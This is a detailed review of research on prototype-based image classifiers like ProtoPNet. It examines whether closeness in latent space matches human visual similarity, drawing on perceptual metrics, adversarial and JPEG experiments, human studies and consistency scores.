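AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG were trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, yet AlexNet agreed with people's judgments at a rate about halfway between the best formula's rate and the rate at which people agreed with each other. Networks trained without any labels did about as well. A measure that always picked the majority's answer would beat an average person, so the human rate isn't the highest possible score.

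Fitting the weights wₗ to human choices improved agreement by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing software. Retraining whole networks on the same choices reduced agreement on those outputs, so even a large set of judgements didn't guarantee a measure that generalises.

It is also unclear how much of this success requires deep features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether they are necessary and proposes a measure based on linear prediction instead.

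### Do better classifiers agree better with people?

Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification tended to predict human choices better. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 722 ImageNet networks and found that it holds only up to a modest accuracy, beyond which better classifiers agreed less with people. ResNet-18 classified 52.0 per cent of small ImageNet pictures correctly and scored 68.5 at predicting human choices, while the more accurate EfficientNet-B5 (66.3 per cent) scored 67.2. Some very shallow networks that Kumar and colleagues stopped training early reached 70.2.

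These differences are small compared with the gap to human consistency, and their cause is unknown. In residual networks such as ResNet, later layers matched human judgements better than early ones, which favours prototype models because ProtoPNet takes its latent vectors from the end of the network. But ProtoPNet then trains those layers further to classify birds, and Kumar and colleagues' results give no reason to expect greater accuracy to bring the distances closer to human judgement.

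Agreement is much weaker when the pictures show different things. Born and colleagues used a dataset in which people saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. For each trial, they combined the two chosen pictures with one the person had not chosen. A model had to identify the unchosen picture as the odd one out, and random guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Born and colleagues tested three large vision models in their original form and in versions that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. They also added a component that reweights the features according to the query picture.

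| Model | Original (%) | Human-aligned (%) | Human-aligned, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 53.6 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 47.1 | 57.1 | 68.5 |
| ViT, trained on class labels | 38.6 | 57.9 | 67.2 |

The ViT trained on class labels, as ProtoPNet's underlying networks are, did barely better than guessing in its original form. ProtoPNet's networks are convolutional and ViT is a transformer, so the result may not hold exactly for ProtoPNet. The similarity judgments are also noisy because each trial has only one person's answer, and Born and colleagues assume that the two chosen pictures resemble each other as well as the query. Even so, a network that ranks distorted copies of one patch well may rank pictures of different objects poorly.

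The improvement after fine-tuning shows that the features contain much of the information people use, but that the raw distances weight it wrongly. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) supports this. Across 1,854 pictures of objects, the distances from different networks typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5, but they agreed closely after researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's features to human odd-one-out choices. Without such fitting, as in ProtoPNet, the choice of network largely determines which pictures count as similar.

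### From patches and pictures to a single latent vector

A prototype match differs from the LPIPS test in ways that mostly weaken the case for the similarity assumption. In the LPIPS test, both candidates are altered copies of the reference. The test can therefore show that a more visible alteration moves the features further, but not whether the network places unrelated patches close together. An explanation fails when the network does this, for example when a leaf's vector is close to a head's.

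LPIPS also averages over every position and several layers, so an odd value in one vector has little effect. ProtoPNet compares one vector from one layer with one prototype, and its extra layers and class-based losses have changed the features learned from ImageNet.

Good agreement on choices between two candidates doesn't ensure good agreement on the best of 49 positions, which is what ProtoPNet picks, because rare errors matter more when there are more candidates. Suppose one position shows the right part, and each of the other 48 has a 2 per cent chance of scoring higher. If those errors were independent, the right position would score highest only 0.98⁴⁸, or 38 per cent, of the time. The true figure should be higher, because real errors are correlated and neighbouring positions often show the same part.

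Bird photographs vary much less than ImageNet pictures, and the prototypes of one species come from birds with the same plumage. Latent distance may therefore group wing stripes well even if it fails to predict how similar people find a dog and a canoe. To test this, researchers have to ask people about the model's own matches, as user studies of prototype models do.

### Texture and shape

If people and networks rely on different properties of a picture, they may disagree about which patches match. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested whether they rely on shape or texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, whereas people mostly go by shape. The same type of network came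 to rely on shape after training on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the preference depends on the training data.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion. In the combined pictures, the second object's texture also covers the background and carries some of that object's contours and colours. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A network's preference between conflicting cues also doesn't show how much it relies on either one.

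Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept. Twenty people took part, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The researchers suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape.

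A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after smoothing and 83 per cent after the coarse shuffle. After the fine shuffle it kept only 28 per cent, while a ResNet-50 with a more recent training recipe kept 62 per cent and people kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

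The smoothing leaves about half the texture by the paper's own measures, so the first figure understates how much the network uses texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may disturb a network more than a person. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that convolutional networks respond only to texture.

Neither study shows what a match with a prototype means. Both measure how networks assign whole photographs to broad categories such as "cat" or "boat", whereas telling two warblers apart may depend on a patch of colour. Burgert and colleagues found that the features networks rely on vary with the domain. Medical models depend more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture. It therefore remains unclear whether a given bird prototype responds to colour, shape or texture. Textual descriptions of prototypes are one attempt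 to tell the user.

### Using one network to grade another

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use LPIPS in their place. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, present a classifier that stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images and explains each decision with the three that contribute most to it. They score how much the chosen images resemble the new one with LPIPS and with DISTS, a related measure of structure and texture. On both, lower means more alike. These are their results on CUB-200-2011 for the top-ranked prototype, with two transformer-based prototype models, ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer, for comparison:

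| Model | LPIPS | DISTS | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.679 | 0.412 | 22.4 |
| ProtoViT | 0.682 | 0.397 | 74.1 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.677 | 0.372 | 50.5 |
| Engram Memory Network | 0.644 | 0.355 | 68.7 |

Kim and Ha report an average improvement of 17.06 per cent in visual similarity over ProtoPFormer across five datasets, but about 5 per cent on birds. The largest gains are on handwritten digits and skin lesions, where whole images are easier to match. Whether ProtoPNet or ProtoViT finds the more similar prototypes depends on which of the two measures is used.

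The ProtoPNet row is weak evidence about ProtoPNet, because the version tested probably hadn't learned useful prototypes. It reached 22.4 per cent accuracy, where the original reached at least 76 on cropped photographs. Also, the new model's prototypes are whole photographs. One of its bird explanations shows three birds clinging to tree trunks in the same pose as the bird in the query, a resemblance that doesn't depend on any single part.

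A second test by Kim and Ha avoids LPIPS. They trained models on 20 broad categories, hiding the five narrower categories within each, and checked whether the top prototype came from the same narrow category as the query. It did 39.9 per cent of the time for their model and 19.5 per cent for ProtoPFormer. They give chance as 1 per cent, but picking at random within the correct broad category would score 20 per cent. Against that baseline, only their model shows signs of finer matching. This is better evidence than the LPIPS scores, although it tests whether images share a category, not whether they look alike.

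Kim and Ha acknowledge that human judgements would be ideal and that their measures are imperfect proxies. LPIPS agrees imperfectly with people even on distorted patches, which Zhang and colleagues designed it to compare. It compares vectors at matching positions, so two similar birds can score as dissimilar because they sit in different corners of their photographs. Its networks were usually trained on ImageNet, as was the encoder of the model being evaluated, so the two may make the same mistakes. If both place a leaf close to a head in feature space, LPIPS will score the two as similar. Kim and Ha could estimate how often this happens by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs.

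## When latent closeness and visual similarity disagree

A network's similarity scores can match human judgment on most distorted patches and still be high for pairs of patches that nobody would call alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, set out to produce such pairs with ProtoPNet. They state the similarity assumption as an equivalence, in which ProtoPNet rates two image patches as similar if and only if a human does. They argue that an explanation needs both directions of this equivalence. "These look alike" explains a decision only to someone who finds the two things alike for the same reasons. Anyone else would have to interpret the latent vectors, which people can't read.

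An explanation mainly shows pairs with high scores, so those pairs are believable only if a small latent distance implies visual similarity. Users also generalise from the pairs they see. After seeing a sparrow's head match a prototype, a user will expect another photograph that looks the same to match it too, which is a safe expectation only if visual similarity implies a small latent distance.

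### The head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the first half on three ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. They started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible part of it, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the best match to an obviously wrong place.

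The search maximises

L = (mean score at the target positions) − (mean score at the original positions),

under the condition that no colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, moves by more than 8. The method is projected gradient descent. At each step it calculates how L responds to every colour value, shifts each value by 2 in the direction that raises L, and pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the limit. Hoffmann and colleagues ran 40 steps and altered only the patches relevant to the scores, not the whole photograph.

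In one of their examples, the head prototype matches the bird's stomach after the change, and scores higher there than it did on the head before. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly. The new scores are high by ProtoPNet's standards: Hoffmann and colleagues call a score of 4 very high, and the sparrow's head in the original ProtoPNet paper scored 3.954. A person would still recognize the altered stomach as a stomach, so a small latent distance does not guarantee visual similarity.

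To measure how often the search works, they randomly drew 200 correctly classified test photographs and attacked the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. The search succeeded on a photograph if, for at least one of the five, the score at another position exceeded the score at the original one. This happened for 99.5 per cent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

This criterion is easy to meet. If the five attempts on a photograph were independent, a success rate of 65 per cent per prototype would be enough to give the 99.5 per cent. The new position may also be right next to the old one, so some successes could still be on the same body part. The experiment also tests the similarity assumption on its own only if the localisation assumption holds, because the latent vector at the stomach may depend partly on pixels from the head.

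Hoffmann and colleagues then tried adversarial training, a standard defence in which the network learns from photographs containing noise designed to mislead it. It aims to prevent wrong classifications, so it was not obvious that it would also keep matches in place.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Photographs on which the search succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
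| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

The defence helps a good deal, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Few people would accept that loss in a bird classifier whose main advantage is that it explains its predictions without losing much accuracy. These results are from 2021 and used a fast version of adversarial training that ran for ten epochs.

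### Compression that the explanation leaves out

The second experiment tests whether patches that look alike to people are also close in latent space. It uses no crafted noise. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all photographs of them as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality. They then trained three new ProtoPNets on these photographs and the unaltered ones of the other 100 species. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint artefacts. Photographs of different species could differ in a similar way by accident if they came from different archives.

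They then took test photographs from the compressed species and compared each prototype's score with and without compression. In their examples, the top prototype's score drops sharply when the compression is removed, although the two versions of the photograph look nearly the same. The best-matching prototypes also often differ between the two versions.

Hoffmann and colleagues show these drops for selected photographs and give no average, so the accuracy figures are the better evidence:

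| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training (%) | Original test photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

Photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in the two test sets, so the entire loss of accuracy comes from the other 100. If both halves contain equally many test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 71, 72 and 63 percentage points, twice the overall drop. The networks had evidently learned to use compression to identify species. The explanation still showed one piece of a bird beside another, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the file format mattered.

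Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the two versions look alike. They call the artefacts barely perceptible, which is plausible for small pictures at a glance, but someone who looks closely may notice compression at 20 per cent quality. The drop in accuracy is so large that this omission hardly affects the conclusion about the network, but it does make the experiment a less clear refutation of the second half of the equivalence.

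This problem takes much less effort to fix. In a further round of training, every photograph had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original test photographs rose to 76.3, 77.7 and 76.3 per cent, and accuracy on the compressed test set was within two points of those figures. The scores of the top prototypes also became more stable, though not fully.

Hoffmann and colleagues say that such countermeasures reduce accuracy, but for compression the size of the drop depends on the comparison. Their ordinary ProtoPNets scored 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 per cent on the original photographs, and random compression lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points from those scores. Accuracy on the compressed test set fell further, from over 80 per cent to about 75, but the higher figure depended on a shortcut in which the network used compression to narrow its choice to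 half of the species.

### From a counterexample to a rate

A single stomach that matches a head in latent space is enough to disprove that latent closeness and visual similarity are equivalent. But a user looking at an explanation wants to know what share of the pairs displayed for ordinary photographs look alike, and she can't learn that from a search for bad matches.

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and within the limit of 8 each can take up to 17 settings, which gives as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions of the same patch. Projected gradient descent would still find a bad match even if such matches made up a tiny fraction of these versions. The 99.5 per cent is therefore the share of photographs for which a deliberate search succeeds, and the share of unaltered photographs with an absurd match could be close to zero or large.

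The JPEG experiment is closer to ordinary use because nobody has to attack the network. But its design ties compression perfectly to species, the arrangement most likely to mislead the network. When compression was random, most of the problem disappeared. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution and accept that prototype explanations are often understandable. They worry more about medical images than about birds, because most people can see that a bird's stomach is not a head, but an odd match between two patches of an X-ray could go unnoticed.

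To estimate the rate, researchers have to check matches from unaltered photographs, either by asking people or by using body-part labels.

### People rate the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human study of ProtoPNet. They also tested ProtoTree, a related model that classifies a photograph by passing it down a decision tree and checking at each branch whether a prototype is present. Each combination of model and task had 50 participants, recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The study did not name the bird species, so participants had to rely on the pictures.

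In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2 per cent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of its wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the one they thought was right. When ProtoPNet had classified the photograph correctly, they chose the right species 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

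The second result mildly supports the similarity assumption. Participants had little to go on except how well the pairs matched, and the pairs for the correct species evidently matched better. But each patch did not necessarily match the right part, because prototypes of the correct species come from birds with the same plumage, and even a wing paired with a back may share its colours.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to its matched region, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, practically zero. One reason for caution is that a correlation shrinks when the scores hardly vary. In one ProtoTree explanation from the study, reproduced in *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), all the scores lie between 0.960 and 0.993. If most of the rated matches had scores in such a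 narrow range, the ratings could not have followed the scores closely even if people and the model broadly agreed.

The ProtoPNet result is harder to interpret than its later citations suggest. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither statistically significant, and conclude that there is a gap between the model and people. They treated a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because rank 1 means the most similar match, so both results point towards agreement. The p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with a sample of only ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes of a species. With ten points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The true correlation in the second task could be anywhere from almost perfect agreement to slight disagreement, so the test was too small to establish a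 gap.

### Two in five

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, designed a larger study partly in response to *HIVE*. They objected to *HIVE*'s rating scales, so they asked participants to choose between pairs instead. They also objected to ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes, which can include parts of the bird that the activation map doesn't cover, so they outlined the area where activation exceeded 70 per cent.

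Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype models, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, on cars and on a set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Annotators compared two pairs of pictures at a time, each showing a prototype and the region it had matched in a new photograph. The two pairs usually came from different models. Annotators marked the pair whose regions were conceptually closer, or chose "Both" or "None". The researchers used only prototypes that were important for the model's decision, so the matches should be among its better ones. Annotators had to pass a qualification test, and anyone who failed the control questions was excluded.

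Over 1,984 such comparisons, annotators rejected most of the matches from every model. They accepted 42.98 per cent of TesNet's matches, 40.41 per cent of ProtoPNet's, and between 31.71 and 36.74 per cent of those from each of the other four models. If the models appeared equally often, each took part in about 570 comparisons, and differences of less than about six points could be due to chance. TesNet and ProtoPNet are therefore indistinguishable on this test.

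The figures may be too low because the instructions ask both for the closer pair and for any pair that is similar, so some annotators may have passed over a reasonable match when the other was better. The study also doesn't measure how often annotators would accept two patches that certainly show the same body part, so we can't tell how much of the 60 per cent shortfall is due to the model. The closest thing to such a benchmark is ACE, a method that groups image segments by their network features. Annotators accepted 30.56 per cent of pairs from the same ACE group, but this benchmark is limited because the groups also depend on a network.

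The same study shows that users can identify a model's prediction from explanations whose matches look wrong. In a third experiment, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with its match, a confidence level and its species number, and guessed which species the model had predicted. They were correct for 96.01 per cent of ProtoPNet's predictions. But a participant could succeed without looking at the pictures, by counting which species number appeared most often near the top. The result confirms that ProtoPNet's final sum is easy to follow, and it doesn't depend on the similarity assumption.

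Davoodi and colleagues also report that TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven classes of cats, dogs and related animals with only one prototype per class, even though its matches looked very unlike the prototypes. Accuracy can be high without visual similarity because the network classifies a wolf correctly whenever the wolf prototype is the nearest of the seven, however far away it is in latent space.

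### Does a prototype stay on one body part?

Part labels make it possible to check every prototype in a model, which would be too much work for annotators. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, by Huang, Xue and colleagues, uses the 15 labelled parts in CUB-200-2011. For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, the researchers centre a 72-by-72-pixel box on the point of highest activation and list the labelled parts inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

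The stability score uses the same boxes. The researchers add random noise to each photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The score is the percentage of cases in which it does. Unlike the noise in the head-on-stomach experiment, this noise isn't aimed at any particular result. These are the scores with DenseNet-121, another standard convolutional network, as the backbone:

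| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.5 | 24.4 | 73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 24.9 | 58.9 | 80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 48.5 | 55.3 | 81.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 61.4 | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| TesNet | 63.1 | 66.1 | 84.8 |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 per cent over five backbones, so at least two thirds of its prototypes failed the test with each one. The consistency score is more representative than the rows of albatross heads in the original paper. It covers all prototypes and all test photographs of the species, whereas the purity score of Nauta and colleagues used only the ten best matches of each prototype.

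A larger box makes consistency easier to achieve and stability harder. A box of 72 by 72 pixels covers about a tenth of the photograph and five times the area of one position in the feature map, so on a bird's head it may take in the eye, beak and crown together. Any one of those parts is enough for consistency, so a prototype that drifts between beak and crown can still pass. Stability requires all the parts in the box to stay the same. If noise moves the maximum by one position, the box moves by 32 pixels and may lose the beak while keeping the eye, which counts as a failure even though the match is still on the head. Some of the failures behind ProtoPNet's stability of 53.8 to 60.4 per cent may therefore be matches that stayed on the same region of the bird.

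The consistency test also unfairly penalises prototypes for parts that are often hidden. A hidden part can't be inside the box, so a prototype for a part visible in fewer than 80 per cent of photographs will usually fail, even if it finds the part whenever it is visible. Like purity, the score measures whether matches share a body part, not whether they look alike.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be more consistent. The table supports this when different models share a backbone, but not when the same model is used with different backbones. ProtoPNet was most consistent with VGG-19 (31.6 per cent), where its accuracy was 78.0 per cent, and least consistent with ResNet-34 (15.1 per cent), where its accuracy was 79.2 per cent.

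The scores also disagree with human judgement about which models are better:

| Model | Matches people accepted as similar (%) | Prototypes people found meaningful on their own (%) | Consistency with ResNet-34 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 43.0 | 95.2 | 53.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 40.4 | 65.5 | 15.1 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35.0 | 60.3 | 39.9 |
| ProtoTree | 35.0 | 89.6 | 10.0 |
| ProtoPool | 31.7 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

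The first two columns come from Davoodi and colleagues and the last from Huang and colleagues. TesNet leads in all three. ProtoPNet is far less consistent than ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet, yet people accepted more of its matches. When annotators had to choose between its match and Deformable ProtoPNet's, they preferred ProtoPNet's 60 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-ups, since the human study used a smaller backbone and included cars and mammals. But the two methods also measure different things, since a prototype for a plumage colour can fail the consistency test even when its matches look good to people. ProtoTree shows a different mismatch, because people understood nine in ten of its prototype images but rejected about two thirds of their matches.

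Later models score higher on the automatic tests. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than those of earlier models on four backbones. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds prototype classifiers on large pretrained vision models, adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with precisely labelled parts. Given the disagreement in the table, a gain in consistency is weak evidence that people would accept more of the matches. Elhadri and colleagues, who reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025, still describe the difference between human and model similarity as unresolved.

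### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested a transformer-based model, ProtoViT, by giving its prototypes the wrong pictures on purpose. They first trained it normally to classify birds. Then they ran photographs of cars through the network and replaced every prototype with the latent representation of the most similar piece of a car. This is the projection step with the wrong photographs. Finally they trained the last layer again, so that it could adjust its weights to the new prototypes. Each figure is the mean of five runs, and the bird species in the third column do not occur in the training data:

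| Backbone | Normal prototypes (%) | Prototypes from other bird species (%) | Prototypes from cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, a classifier that explains every bird by comparing it with cars was only 1.5 points less accurate than the normal one, and pieces of cars worked as well as pieces of unfamiliar birds. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird is a least auklet is that its eye resembles a car's headlight. ProtoViT adds the cosine similarities of up to four small patches, for a maximum score of 4, and this match scores 3.23.

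Baniecki and Biecek take the result as a sign that prototype networks are not inherently interpretable. It shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee trustworthy prototype images, but it is weaker evidence about normal prototypes, for two reasons.

The first concerns the last layer. The model compares each photograph with 2,000 prototypes, and that many similarity scores carry a great deal of information about the photograph whatever the prototypes are. A retrained last layer may be able to recover the species from them even if no single match makes sense. The researchers found that accuracy falls as they replace more prototypes and that retraining the last layer affects the outcome, and they call for work that separates the two influences. A useful control would replace the prototypes with random vectors. If accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, the experiment would be evidence about the last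 layer and would reveal very little about similarity between birds and cars.

The second reason is that some of the matches do look alike in color. Orange plumage matches orange paint, blue feathers match blue bodywork, and a black wing matches a black car door. A person who sees an orange bird beside an orange car can understand what the network may have picked up, and would object only that it has nothing to do with species. Baniecki and Biecek warn against such readings, because people easily find a resemblance between two pictures placed side by side. Their warning applies to the *HIVE* participants who accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, and equally to the albatross heads and wing stripes that first made the similarity assumption look plausible.

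Latent closeness and visual similarity can disagree even when a network has a decoder that turns its prototypes into images. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) extended Li and colleagues' 2017 model for handwritten digits by stacking several layers of prototypes. They designed one experiment to show that a network can classify accurately even when a prototype that looks like a 0 works internally more like a 1. They report that such mismatches can arise by accident as well as by design.

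## Training prototypes to match what people see

When a network matches two patches that look different to a person, researchers can leave the network unchanged and tell the user which property produced the match, such as colour or texture. This can make the match understandable, but the patches still look different. Researchers can instead change the training so that the network makes matches a person would also make.

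### Altering one property at a time

A prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird, can score highly against a patch of a different colour on another species. A user who took the prototype to stand for "green" would think the network had made a mistake. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* presents a way to find out what produced such a score. It works on a finished ProtoPNet:

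1. Alter one property of the photograph. Averaging it with its greyscale copy lowers the saturation, and blending it with a uniform grey lowers the contrast. A third alteration shifts the hues. Moving pixels along a sine wave bends the shapes, and a denoising filter smooths the texture.
2. Pass the original and the altered photograph through the network, and read off the prototype's similarity score at the same position in both.
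3. Subtract the altered score from the original. The fall is the local importance of that property for this prototype and this photograph.
4. Average the falls over all training photographs, giving each photograph a weight equal to its original score. The result is the property's global importance for the prototype.

An example with invented scores shows why the weights are needed. Suppose a prototype shows a red webbed foot. On a photograph with visible feet it scores 4.0, which falls to 2.5 when the hue is changed and to 3.8 when the shapes are bent. The local importance is therefore 1.5 for hue and 0.2 for shape. In a second photograph the feet are under water, and the prototype scores 0.5 whatever the researchers alter. A plain average would halve the importance of hue to 0.75 because the feet are hidden in the second photograph. Weighting each photograph by its original score gives (4.0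 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 4.5, or 1.33, for hue and 0.18 for shape.

The researchers found one such prototype. It shows webbed feet, but hue mattered most, and the best matches from other species were red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and it also matched birds with black eyes. These patches all had light and dark stripes around the eye. The catbird match came from the dotted pattern.

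The importance scores have two quirks. First, the researchers adjusted the alterations until each moved the latent vectors by the same average distance. This makes the five properties comparable within a prototype, but it hides whether the network is generally more sensitive to some properties than others, because a property with little effect gets a stronger alteration. Second, the similarity score is logarithmic. With ε at 0.0001, adding 0.01 to the squared distance lowers a score of 6.4 by about 2.0 and a score of 1.44 by only 0.02, so the same change seems about eighty times as important for the closer match.

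There is little evidence that the descriptions are reliable. The researchers compared global scores from training and test photographs and report no significant difference, but the p-values they print are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. They also checked whether prototypes that look alike get similar descriptions, but they counted two prototypes as visually similar if their latent distance was below 0.15, so the check assumes that prototypes close together in latent space look alike.

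The researchers didn't ask users to judge the descriptions, arguing that the scores describe the network's perception and not a person's. That is a fair reason not to let users decide which property mattered. But they also claim that the descriptions help people predict the network's behaviour, which a user study could test.

### A prototype with several pictures

Even a correct description may be too vague. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object that "color is important" doesn't specify which colour. *This Looks Like Those* raises the same objection about texture, and lets users work out the property from examples. If the examples for a prototype are a blue wing, a blue back and a blue crown, the prototype probably stands for blue. The wing alone could just as well stand for feathers, a wing's outline or a striped texture.

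ProtoConcepts replaces each prototype's single point in latent space with a ball that has a centre and a learned radius r. It uses ProtoPNet's similarity score, with d as the distance to the centre, but caps the score at log((r + 1) / (r + ε)). All latent vectors with d² below r get this maximum score, so every training patch inside the ball illustrates the prototype equally well. The model needs no projection, and it doesn't use any prototype whose ball is empty at the end of training.

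The invented species described earlier had a "head" prototype that also matched a leaf. ProtoPNet would illustrate that prototype with the head alone. If r were slightly above 0.01, the ball would contain one head and two leaves, and a user who saw all three would know that something was wrong. But the ball only reveals the mixture and doesn't correct it. It also removes a distinction that ProtoPNet made, because the head's score drops from 9.2 to about 4.6, the same as the leaves.

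The training may even encourage mixtures. To fill the balls, an extra loss term pulls the k nearest prototypes of the correct class towards some patch in each training image. For ProtoPNet, k is 10, the number of prototypes per class, so the term pulls every prototype towards a patch in every training photograph of its species, even if the photograph doesn't show the part in question. A second term counteracts this by penalising large radii. ProtoConcepts reached about the same accuracy as the models it modifies, but accuracy doesn't measure whether users infer the right property from the pictures.

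How the software chooses the pictures also matters. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) describes prototypes learned by self-supervision, without class labels, for research on the visual brain. They respond to themes such as airplanes, faces and crowds. To illustrate a prototype, the researchers can use CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, to compare the images that activate the prototype most strongly and select 20 that share a concept. These images clearly show one thing the prototype responds to, but if it responded to both suns and dogs, all 20 might show suns.

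### Two views of the same patch

Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to prevent mixed prototypes. They blame class-based losses for such prototypes, so they begin training without class labels.

PIP-Net uses each channel of the feature map, meaning each entry of the latent vectors, as a prototype instead of having separate prototype vectors. At every position, a softmax turns the entries into shares that add up to 1, so that a patch ideally belongs to only one prototype. A prototype's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the image. PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the training patches that have the highest scores.

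In the first stage, the software makes two altered versions, or views, of each image. Let z′ and z″ be the latent vectors at the same position in the two views. The alignment loss is

L = −(average over all positions of log(z′ · z″)).

With three prototypes, the loss at a position is 0 if both views give (1, 0, 0). If both give (0.5, 0.5, 0), the loss is 0.69 because the patch is split between two prototypes, even though the vectors are identical. If one view gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9, 0), the loss is 1.71. Minimizing the loss therefore encourages the model to assign each patch to a single prototype and keep it there when the image changes.

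The network could satisfy this loss by assigning every patch in the dataset to one prototype. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents this by penalising any prototype that is absent from a whole batch of images.

After ten rounds of this pretraining, Nauta and colleagues add the class labels and train the whole network for sixty more. The last layer's weights cannot be negative, and the training objective pushes most of them to zero. With the ConvNeXt backbone, a newer convolutional network, PIP-Net used 495 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Explanations contained ten prototypes on average, four of which supported the predicted species. If no relevant prototype is present, all class scores stay near zero, and the model can return no prediction.

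### What the two views teach

Nauta and colleagues say they build human perception into the training by choosing alterations after which a person still sees the two views as similar. What the network learns therefore depends on those alterations. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes them as photometric, meaning they change properties such as brightness, contrast and colour. The loss compares the same grid position in both views, so a shift or rotation would have to be the same in each.

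The network thus learns to treat a wing in a darker exposure as the same wing, as people do. But people can also see the difference in shade, and a birdwatcher needs it to distinguish species that differ mainly in shade. An alteration that is harmless for cars may therefore train a bird classifier to overlook a field mark. People also recognise a head from the front and from the side, or on two different birds, but two altered versions of one photograph show only the same bird from the same angle.

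A larger gap in the argument is that the alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself. Like weight sharing, this brings some similar-looking patches together but doesn't keep dissimilar ones apart. Suppose the network assigned all suns and all dogs to one prototype in both views. The alignment loss could still be zero, and the tanh loss would only require the other prototypes to appear somewhere in the batch. Pretraining without labels removes ProtoPNet's reward for merging the two, but it doesn't directly penalize merging them. If PIP-Net does keep suns and dogs apart, that must be in large part because the pretrained backbone already gives them different latent vectors.

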